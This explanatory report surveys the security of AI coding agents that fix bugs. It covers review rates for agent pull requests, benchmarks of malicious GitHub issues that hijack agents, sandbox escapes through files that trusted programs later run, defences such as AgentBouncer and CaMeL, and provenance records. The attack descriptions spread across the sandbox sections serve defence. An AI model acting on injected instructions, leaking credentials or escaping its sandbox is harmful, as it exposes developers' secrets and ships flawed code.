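In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested real reviewers without their knowledge. They used false names to send small patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each patch was meant to fix a minor problem while introducing the conditions for a vulnerability. They called these patches "hypocrite commits", and the idea is much like that of a functionally correct but vulnerable patch from a repair agent. They said they always stepped in before anyone could merge a flawed patch.

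Kernel developers later traced five patches to the false accounts. One was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account, and another was meant to be flawed but turned out to be correct. Maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not always because they had noticed the planted problem. Three patches are too few to estimate a detection rate, because reviewers who accepted half of all such patches would still reject three in a row one time in eight.

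The experiment caused an outcry when it became widely known in April 2021. The researchers had experimented on kernel maintainers, many of them volunteers, without their consent. They had also taken up the maintainers' time and risked leaving flaws in software that runs on phones and servers around the world. The university's ethics board had decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects. After more faulty patches arrived from the same research group, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, but said the newer patches weren't part of the experiment.

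The clean-up produced better evidence about review than the experiment did. Kernel developers re-examined 435 contributions from the university and found that most were correct but 39 still needed fixing. Experienced reviewers had let those faults through even though nobody was known to be trying to deceive them.

Human review can fail when the attacker becomes a maintainer, as happened with xz Utils. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the compression tool for about two years, while other accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version containing a backdoor that could have let the attacker take over some Linux servers. Part of the backdoor appeared only in the release files, so reviewing every change in the repository wouldn't have revealed all of it.

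Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about a month later while investigating why remote logins had become roughly half a second slower. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few computers in everyday use. His investigation stopped it from spreading further, but it wasn't a patch review and came after the software had been released.

### How much review do agents' patches get?

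Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Some projects now restrict who can submit them. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for.

Much of the research on pull requests by AI agents uses *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that 8,106 of those, about a quarter, are bug fixes. Maintainers reject many agent patches. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that they merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61%, in projects with at least 500 stars.

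Estimates of how many patches get a review vary widely. The table draws on *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) and *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026).

| Study and sample | What it counts | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
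|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, projects with at least 100 stars | No review, even by AI | 61% | Not compared |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No review, even by AI | 29% | 35% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged in February 2026 | No human review | About 12% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, average project over the whole period | Someone besides the author, or the person who ran the agent, took part | 25% | 48% |
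| *Co-Modifying Application Code*, AIDev | Merged with no comment or review from anyone else | 79% | Not given |
| *Co-Modifying Application Code*, contributors without special access | Someone else reviewed it | 64% | 83% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of review. If a developer asks an agent for a patch and then reads it, the patch counts as reviewed in Agarwal and colleagues' 12% figure but not in the "anyone else" figures. The developer's own reading can help catch a planted flaw, since the developer didn't write the code. But a developer who believes a misleading bug report may find the resulting patch reasonable, so review by a second person matters more here than the 12% figure suggests.

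The projects also differ. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests from agents and from people in the same repositories, people took part in reviewing both about equally often. However, 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on pull requests from people.

Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025, but this share later fell to about 12%. The median time to merge rose from around 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents' pull requests, and from about five hours to eight for people's. These times include waiting, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading.

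Comment counts give mixed evidence of how closely people review agents' code. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agents' pull requests got no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

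### Do reviewers become less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, using about seven months of AIDev data. They approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

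Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' work because the agents improved, which would be sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule this out. They argue against it because approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

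This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that reviewers relax. It is consistent with the finding that more agent pull requests now get a review, because a project can review more patches while reading each one less closely. An attacker benefits from lower scrutiny even if it is justified. If an agent's last hundred patches were fine, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be fine too, and an attacker can exploit that expectation with an adversarial issue.

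*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. The survey measured their opinions and did not observe them reviewing code.

### Must a person always give the final approval?

One side holds that a person should approve every change before it enters a product. The strongest support for this view is the failure rate of automatic checks, since even the best combinations tested on adversarial issues missed between a quarter and a third of the attacks. A person can also use information from outside the patch. Both engineers at Manji's startup said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something else, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when they only read the code. The practitioners in the survey also wanted a human to be clearly accountable for each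 change, and an AI reviewer can't take responsibility for an approval.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues instead that agents should review routine changes and people should review only the risky ones. Monperrus contends that a person skimming hundreds of lines of plausible code provides an appearance of safety, and that the review queue grows as agents write faster. Anthropic merges over 30,000 changes a day, according to Manji. Spending five minutes on each would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people reviewing for a full eight-hour day. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that this pace is manageable, but the same calculation applies to any organisation merging that many changes.

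Some evidence suggests that less human review needn't mean more accidents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that the odds of a security smell, a pattern that often indicates a weakness, were 37% lower in agents' code than in people's. The software company Honeycomb reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that it roughly doubled its merges on peak weekdays with AI. Its incidents rose about in proportion, so the number per change seems to have stayed about the same. Both results are weak evidence about sabotage, because an attacker chooses the flaw and tries to avoid causing a noticeable incident.

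Monperrus presents no new experiment, and the evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most for planted flaws, that people rubber-stamp agents' code. That claim rests on a 2015 study, which predates such agents. Yu and colleagues' results support it better. Monperrus also accepts that a reviewing agent may miss the same defects as the agent that wrote the code, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. To catch missed defects, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, but this helps less if their models make the same mistakes, as related models can.

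The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and security-critical code in regulated systems. Anthropic recommends that AI run the same checks on every pull request while people judge whether the change does what they intended and whether its risk is acceptable. They still disagree about whether a routine bug fix needs a person's approval, which matters because adversarial issues are designed to look like requests for routine bug fixes.

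### Reviewing by risk

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review 800 patches from its agents. If it reads all of them, it has three minutes for each. If it reads only the riskiest 10% and leaves the rest to automatic checks, it can spend 30 minutes on each of those 80.

Let c(t) be the chance that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a patch catches a planted flaw, and let q be the share of planted flaws that fall in the selected patches. Reviewing by risk catches more of them if

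q × c(30) > c(3)

Nobody has measured these numbers. If reviewers caught 10% of planted flaws with a quick look and 50% with a careful one, q would need to be above 20%. Picking patches at random would give a q of 10%, so the selection would only have to be slightly more than twice as good as chance.

Projects already seem to review some kinds of agent changes more than others. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, among projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites research showing that agents' security-related pull requests take longer to review and are merged less often. Projects on GitHub can make the same kind of distinction by limiting Copilot's approvals to chosen file paths.

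Attackers can target the code that reviewers skip. In their CI attacks, Przymus and colleagues put the harmful code in tests, which look harmless because customers never run them. SWEADV's flaws came from fixes to ordinary bugs, such as one in Astropy's code for combining models, which no sensible list of security-critical files would include.

A project therefore has to consider what a patch does as well as which files it changes. A patch deserves careful review if it removes a check, starts another program or alters the tests, whichever files it changes, or if it was prompted by a stranger's report. Reviewers could also closely read a random sample of the remaining patches, so that an attacker could not count on any kind of change escaping close review.

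## What do sandboxes and limited permissions prevent?

Reviewing a patch can't undo harm done during the run, such as a leaked password, so a project also has to limit what the agent can do while it works. Experiments suggest that well-chosen limits block many attempts at theft and destruction without interfering much with ordinary repairs. These limits do very little to stop a flawed patch, because the agent has to be allowed to submit its patch.

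### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can confine a repair agent to the project's own files. It can block all network connections or allow only those to listed sites, such as a package registry. It can also keep passwords and tokens out of the agent's reach, and cap computing time so that a stuck or hijacked agent doesn't run up a large bill. These limits apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the access its task requires.

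Products set different limits. According to Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, Cursor's sandbox let the agent read files anywhere on the machine but write only in the project folder, while Claude Code's limited both reading and writing to the current folder. Wide read access matters on a developer's own computer, which often holds keys to other systems.

Many protections are also off by default. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding agent harnesses, the software that turns language models into agents. They confirmed 205 cases in which a product had a mechanism, and in 109 of those the user had to enable it. Excluding automatic approval, a mechanism that removes a protection, 83 of the remaining 175 (47%) were off by default.

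### A stolen secret and a planted flaw

Suppose a bug report tricks an agent into sending a secret to an outsider's server. The agent has to read the secret and then connect to the server. A sandbox could block either step, but the connection is often easier to judge, because an agent has many legitimate reasons to read a file and few to send it to an unknown server.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested this kind of attack against a defence that checks an agent's actions as they happen. A planted program tried to read a configuration file and send its contents to an outside server. The defence let the program read the file in three of the four versions of the attack, but blocked every attempt to send the contents.

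Limiting a sandbox's network access does not stop secrets from leaving by a permitted route. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a hijacked agent that is allowed to send email and can put sensitive data in a plausible message. A repair agent always has a permitted route because it submits patches, and it often posts comments too. On a public project, anyone can read both. It is therefore safer to keep secrets out of the sandbox than to rely on restricting how data can leave it.

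Now suppose the bug report tricks the agent into writing a vulnerability. Let A(p) be the set of operations the agent needs to produce and submit a patch p, such as reading certain files, editing others and running the tests. A sandbox that permits the set of operations S allows the patch if

A(p) ⊆ S

Any sandbox that allows an honest patch also allows a harmful one that edits the same files and needs the same commands. The sandbox might catch a flaw that does something forbidden during testing, but the adversarial issues in the earlier experiments produced flaws that ordinary tests don't trigger.

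Joos and Pradel designed their defence to prevent harm to the machine, the user and third parties, so poor code changes are outside its scope. They also warn that it may miss code that causes harm only when a later CI job runs it. CI therefore needs its own sandbox, which must contain no secrets when CI tests an unapproved patch.

### Unsafe actions in 2,776 of 4,176 runs

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested how often malicious issues led three commercial agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, to do something unsafe. The agents ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The malicious requests got past every safeguard 66.5% of the time. Nearly all the refusals came from the models rather than the software around them. The GPT models were broadly vulnerable, while Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to refuse actions with serious consequences.

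Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, a database entry on the study, gives the numbers behind that rate. The researchers turned six genuine issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious variants, placing the request in the issue itself, a comment, a PDF or another attachment. Six combinations of agent and model each received all 696 variants, and 2,776 of the 4,176 runs ended in an unsafe action, such as installing packages or changing a repository's configuration.

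The effective sample is much smaller than 4,176 runs, because more than 100 variants came from each of the six original issues, and variants of the same issue probably tend to succeed or fail together. The margin of error is therefore probably larger than the 1.4 percentage points or so that independent runs would give, and a different six issues could give a noticeably different rate. The study is good evidence that these products, as sold in early 2026, often acted on a stranger's unsafe request. It is weaker evidence about the damage, because installing an unwanted package in a container that the project then throws away is much less serious than installing it on a developer's laptop.

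On 25 June 2026, 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla, showed that asking Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project could give an attacker control of the developer's laptop. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the repository contained no malicious code. The agent followed what looked like ordinary setup steps, and the harmful part came from the internet while those steps were running.

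The attacker then had the same access as the developer. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that this could expose source code, cloud credentials and GitHub tokens. Scanning the repository beforehand would have found little. A sandbox that allowed connections only to a few known sites would probably have blocked both the download and the attacker's connection. Keeping the developer's credentials out of the sandbox would have left less to steal. 0DIN's single demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

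Attacks that hide instructions on GitHub seem to be rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. It found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run CI. When the researchers replayed these attacks, only one model followed any of them, and it followed none after hidden comments were removed from the text. Removing hidden comments takes little effort, so projects have little reason not to do it, but neither this step nor the search covers harmful requests in visible text.

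### What the limits cost in completed work

Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of switching on a protection. They built 23 coding tasks that contained both legitimate work and traps, and ran 2,500 trials with six harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. They scored each trial with separate checks for the work and for the attacks.

| Setting switched on | Change in attack checks that succeeded (percentage points) | Change in work checks passed (percentage points) |
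|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of the agent's actions | +66.4 | +18.3 |
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| Only listed commands allowed | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Listed commands blocked | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Limits on file locations | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Limits on external tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |

Automatic approval raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. When it was off, a second language model reviewed the agent's requests, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how well human approval works.

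Each row used its own set of tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the protections. How much network isolation hinders an agent depends on the work. The tasks for that row required network connections, and those requirements account for 161 of the 162 work checks that the agents lost. On checks of the code itself, the agents passed 436 of 480 with isolation, compared with 437 without it. A repair agent whose project already has its dependencies installed might therefore work almost as well offline. Read-only mode severely limits a repair agent, because repairing code means changing it.

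Some protections improved the agents' work by blocking attacks that had been spoiling it. For example, agents stopped copying a signing key into reports that shouldn't have contained one.

Joos and Pradel's experiment is closer to repair, since the agent worked on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Their system, AgentBouncer, checks each request to the operating system before it takes effect. It settles most requests using fixed rules and remembered decisions, and uses a language model to judge whether the remaining actions are safe and needed for the task. It refuses unsafe actions, and requires higher confidence in an action's safety when the need for it is less clear. On an average task, the system made about 28,000 decisions, of which the model made eight.

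The researchers combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them, which gave 340 attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift, which checks each action against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel, which stops a program after it does something unsafe | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentSpec, which applies handwritten rules to each command | 28.8% | 63.5% |
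| Llama Guard, a safety model, checking each command | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed rules alone | 0% | 8.2% |

With no defence, nearly every attack worked, partly because half of them were hidden in a tool or test that the agent had good reason to run. In those cases, the model had no suspicious request to refuse. Drift failed for a similar reason, as it monitored the agent's commands but not what they did when they ran. AgentSentinel monitored those effects but sometimes responded after the damage was done.

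With only 85 bugs, one bug moves the last column by more than a percentage point, so small differences there aren't meaningful. The drop to 8.2% with fixed rules is real, but it overstates how much an ordinary sandbox would hinder the agent. Those rules were meant to settle routine cases and leave the rest to the model, so on their own they stopped the agent from editing the code it was supposed to fix. A sandbox that lets the agent edit its own copy of the project avoids that problem, and Zhu and colleagues found that limits on file locations barely reduced the agent's performance.

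AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each repair. Most of the 36 attacks that got through were steps that looked harmless on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Attacks that put instructions in the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. The judging model also reads that description, so a persuasive bug report can influence both it and the agent.

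### When other programs trust the agent's files

A sandbox can also work as designed and still fail to contain the agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings about Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it with fewer restrictions.

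Cursor fixed the flaws in its product, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid the researchers a bounty. A flaw that affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI also has a fix. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the Antigravity flaws.

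The condition does make an attack harder, as Google says. But developers often open unfamiliar repositories, as in the 0DIN demonstration, and a repair agent routinely reads text written by strangers. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which has a product to sell, but the other vendors' fixes are good evidence that the problem was real.

Their general advice is to treat any project file as sensitive if it can make another program run something, and to require approval before an agent creates or changes such a file. Running the agent in a temporary cloud machine should also help, because none of the developer's other software is there to act on the agent's files. But the project's CI and its developers' tools will still read whatever the patch contains once it leaves that machine.

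### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

The limits described so far apply regardless of what the agent has read. A stricter approach takes privileges away from any model that has read untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, say that once an agent has read such text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle.

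| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, if the request is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
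| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | The values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once they have served their purpose | Decisions made before the deletion |

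For software engineering, they consider the dual model with strict formatting the safest choice. A model without tools converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description, such as one with method names of at most 30 characters, and the coding agent sees only that description. The agent therefore loses all explanations and examples, a drawback they describe but do not quantify.

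A project could treat bug reports the same way, passing on only the file, the failing input and the expected result. This would remove SWExploit's invented technical evidence, but also honest explanations. It wouldn't help if the expected result were itself the harmful change, as in the request to drop Django's security check.

CaMeL, a 2025 system built on the code-then-execute pattern, has the most test results. If u is the user's trusted request and d is the untrusted data, a planning model writes a program π from u alone, and the system then runs π on d:

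actions = π(d), where π = Plan(u)

The data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and can block actions such as emailing private data to a stranger.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent gives work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without it and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted but then included it in its instructions to the next agent, which trusted it. The same could happen in a repair pipeline if one agent summarised an issue and another treated the summary as instructions. Keeping instructions and data in separate channels between agents reduced the success rate to 0.0%. This also reduced the amount of work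 the agents completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

Those tests didn't involve fixing bugs, and CaMeL is poorly suited to repair. As Joos and Pradel point out, it commits to a plan in advance, whereas a repair agent has to change its plan when a test fails. A more basic difficulty is that the issue is both the request and the untrusted data. The planner has to read the issue to work out what to fix, but that lets the stranger who wrote it influence the plan. Even with a fixed plan to edit a file, run the tests and submit the result, the attacker could still influence what goes into the file.

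### Keeping write access away from the agent

GitHub uses a less strict form of separation in its Agentic Workflows. A model such as Claude or Codex runs in a sandbox with read-only access to GitHub, no secrets and connections only to approved sites. According to GitHub, the agent can prepare a patch or a comment, but only a separate job with narrow permissions can publish it, after checking the output.

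GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the design assumes the agent will try to misuse whatever access it has. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the checks include a scan for leaked secrets and malicious code. An AI model performs part of that scan, so it may miss the same kinds of problems as the model judges that failed to catch many of SWEADV's patches.

Taking away an agent's write access doesn't protect the data it can read. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security published on 6 July 2026. In it, a public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. The workflow used only permissions it had been granted, but together they could expose private information. An agent that reads strangers' issues should therefore be able to read only the repository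 it is repairing.

When a job needs a credential, a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. If Cline's publishing token had expired at the end of each run, it would probably have been useless by the time of the unauthorised release. Expiry wouldn't stop a thief who acted immediately, however.

The publishing job can also reject patches that change certain files, such as CI settings, the agent's standing instructions and the sensitive project files that Cohen and colleagues warn about. Blocking all changes to tests is harder to justify, because a good repair often adds one. A project could let the agent add tests but not change existing ones, which would stop it from weakening them. New tests can still contain harmful code, as in Przymus and colleagues' CI attacks, so CI should still run without secrets.

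Fixed output formats work best when the agent's task needs only a few possible outputs. If an agent that sorts issues can return only one of ten labels, a hijacked agent can only apply the wrong label. A repair agent has to write code, so its output can't be that narrow. The publishing job can check that a patch is in the right format, stays under a size limit and avoids the forbidden files, but the new code could still do almost anything the programming language allows.

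## What can provenance records prove about a patch?

If someone finds a planted flaw after it has passed every check, the project can use provenance records to find out which issue, model and tool produced it, and what else came from the same source. The records can also show that someone swapped a tool or model on its way to the user, but they can't show that a patch is safe.

### From a file to a signed record

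Provenance starts with a cryptographic hash, a number that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two files with the same hash, so a hash identifies an exact file. Git, which most projects use to track changes, also gives every commit, or saved version of a project, its own hash.

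A hash doesn't show who made the file. To show that, a publisher signs a message m with a secret key sk, and anyone with the matching public key pk can check the signature σ:

σ = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1 if the signature is valid

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. For a piece of software, the message might be

m = (H(f), source commit, build system, build steps)

Someone who receives the file and its attestation then makes three checks:

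1. They calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the attestation.
2. They verify the signature.
3. They compare the signer, source and build system with the ones they expected.

Three open projects supply most of the tooling for provenance records. One of them, in-toto, provides a common format for attestations, so that one tool can read attestations made by another. Version 1 of its statement format pairs the hashes of some files with a claim about them.

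Sigstore makes signing easier because developers no longer have to guard a secret key for years. A thief who stole such a key could sign anything with it. With Sigstore, a person or a CI job proves its identity and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what provenance records should contain and how far to trust them. According to SLSA's *Build* page, software at build level 1 has a record of how it was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened service that also protects against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for source code, the highest of which requires two-party review.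 The source levels matter more for repair agents, because a planted flaw enters through the source code.

Provenance records work well against someone who changes software between the repository and the user. An automated build from the public source would have lacked the part of the xz Utils backdoor that appeared only in the release files. The altered version of Cline, published with a stolen token, presumably couldn't have carried an attestation from Cline's own build system. The missing attestation would have protected users only if Cline normally supplied attestations and the users' software rejected versions without them.

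### What to record about each patch

Przymus and colleagues recommend keeping a record for every patch an agent writes, and connect the idea to SLSA and Sigstore. They propose the first four entries in the table. The last two would also help in an investigation.

| Entry | What a maintainer could learn from it later |
|---|---|
| The issue behind the patch | Who asked for the change, and what else they asked for |
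| The agent's identity | Which other patches came from the same tool |
| Results of the issue filters | Whether a filter raised a warning that somebody ignored |
| Results of tests and other validation | What the project checked before merging |
| Model version | Which other patches the same model wrote |
| Human approver | Whether a person approved the change, and whom to ask about it |

Some of these entries are harder to record than they look. Whoever opened a GitHub issue can edit it after the agent has read it, so the project should save the text as the agent received it. Users of a hosted model have to rely on the provider's version name because they can't hash weights they don't have. An approver's name may also be misleading, as at Manji's startup, where agents approved patches through a person's account.

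The agent shouldn't write its own record, since a hijacked agent could falsify it. A separate job that the agent can't alter should collect and sign the entries. Even that job can't be trusted if malicious code runs in it. In May 2026, an attacker got malicious code into the release job of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the code took the job's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

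### From one bad patch to the others

Suppose a project has merged 1,000 patches from its repair agent, and a maintainer discovers that one of them removed a security check. The records show that the person whose issue prompted that patch also prompted five others. Of the 1,000 patches, 120 came from the same release of the agent and 700 from the same model version.

The maintainer would start with the five patches. At half an hour each, they would take two and a half hours to read, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. If several of the five also weaken security, the likely cause is a series of adversarial issues, and the project can stop its agent from acting on that person's reports.

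If the five are clean, the maintainer can look at the tool and the model. Similar flaws may turn up in patches the tool wrote for unrelated users. If only one release produced them, though earlier and later releases used the same model, someone may have tampered with that release. If several releases that share a model produced them, the model is the more likely cause.

A set of 120 patches might contain as many as seven accidental flaws at the background rate of up to 6% found on SWE-bench, so a mixture of unrelated flaws would be weak evidence of sabotage. Finding the same unusual flaw in several patches would be much stronger evidence.

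A clean sample also proves less than it seems to. If n randomly chosen patches contain no flaw, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. A maintainer who read 60 of the model's 700 patches and found nothing could rule out a rate above about 5%, but that would still allow around 35 flawed patches. This also assumes that the maintainer recognises a flaw on sight.

An attacker can make the search harder by filing each issue from a new account. The maintainer would then have to look for similar wording, or for patches that weakened the same protection. A random sample could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. But if somebody later discovers the trigger, the project can search the saved text and code for it and find every patch it might have affected.

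### Signed models and lists of ingredients

Publishers can sign models as well as programs. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in 2025. A model usually consists of many large files, so the tool calculates a hash for each one and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation and see whether a file has changed or gone missing. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue this way. But a publisher can also sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

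A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for AI models and the datasets used to develop them. The maker of Composer 2, for example, built it on a Moonshot model. A bill of materials naming that original model, unlike a patch record naming only Composer 2, would help a company that later needed to find code written by Moonshot's models or models built on them.

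However, the supplier writes the list, and a customer who has only the finished weights can't easily check it. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredients on a food label, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and sealed packaging that make the label believable. For a model, the equivalent would be a signed record of each training run.

### Which commits came from an agent?

In 2026, what provenance records can prove about a patch depends on the tool and its settings. GitHub's cloud agent leaves the most complete trail because it signs its commits and logs its sessions. Claude Code names Claude as a co-author in the commit message, but the user can turn this off. Przymus and colleagues observe that repair tools often make labelling and logging optional, which limits what anyone can find out after an incident.

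The Linux kernel's guidelines ask contributors who used an AI tool to add a line with the tool's name and model version. They also forbid AI agents from adding the sign-off that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code, because only a person can legally certify this.

A line in a commit message is ordinary text that anyone can invent or delete. It helps a project keep track of honest contributors but is poor evidence against a dishonest one. A signature from the agent's own account is better evidence, because producing it requires the agent's credentials. It still can't identify code that somebody copied out of an agent and committed under their own name.

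### Accurate records of harmful software

A provenance record can be complete, correctly signed and accurate even if the patch makes the project less secure. When Przymus and colleagues asked SWE-agent to undo a Django security fix, a safety filter passed the issue and a model judge declared it suitable for automated repair. Neither CodeQL nor Copilot's review then flagged the patch. A signed record of these results would be accurate, even though the patch restored the vulnerability. According to SLSA, its levels don't show whether developers wrote secure code, and don't address organisations that deliberately make malicious software.

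The same applies to the tools. Amazon shipped the malicious version of its Q extension as an official release, so an attestation for it could have correctly named Amazon's repository and build system.

In June 2026, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm that steals credentials. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) reports that the packages had valid SLSA provenance and that npm accepted them. The attackers had used a compromised maintainer's account to publish from temporary branches, without touching the protected main branch. The provenance correctly named those branches, but nobody had checked whether releases were supposed to come from them. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September case in which another compromised package had valid provenance.

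A user could in principle reject any release from an unexpected branch, but npm doesn't require provenance for installation, and insisting on it would rule out a lot of popular software. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* looked at the 27 most-downloaded packages and found that about half didn't use npm's system for publishing with automatic provenance. The sample is tiny, but a great many projects depend on these packages.

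### A repository's name and its owner

That system, Trusted Publishing, replaces long-lived publishing tokens. A maintainer specifies which repository and release workflow may publish a package, and npm gives that workflow a credential that lasts a few minutes. The security company Bloom found that npm identified a repository by its name until the first successful release. If the owner had renamed or deleted the repository, someone else might be able to claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package.

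Bloom demonstrated the attack on a package it controlled. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a release made this way would carry a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. That repository's name matched the one on record with npm, so a user who compared only names could have missed the change of owner.

More than 1,500 packages, together downloaded over a million times a month, were vulnerable. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. New publishing arrangements now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses them. According to npm's documentation, quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the first successful release ties the arrangement to the repository's "immutable identity". GitHub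 told Zorz that the change limits the risk from names that pass to new owners. It didn't say whether it had also tied older arrangements to permanent identities. Nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw.

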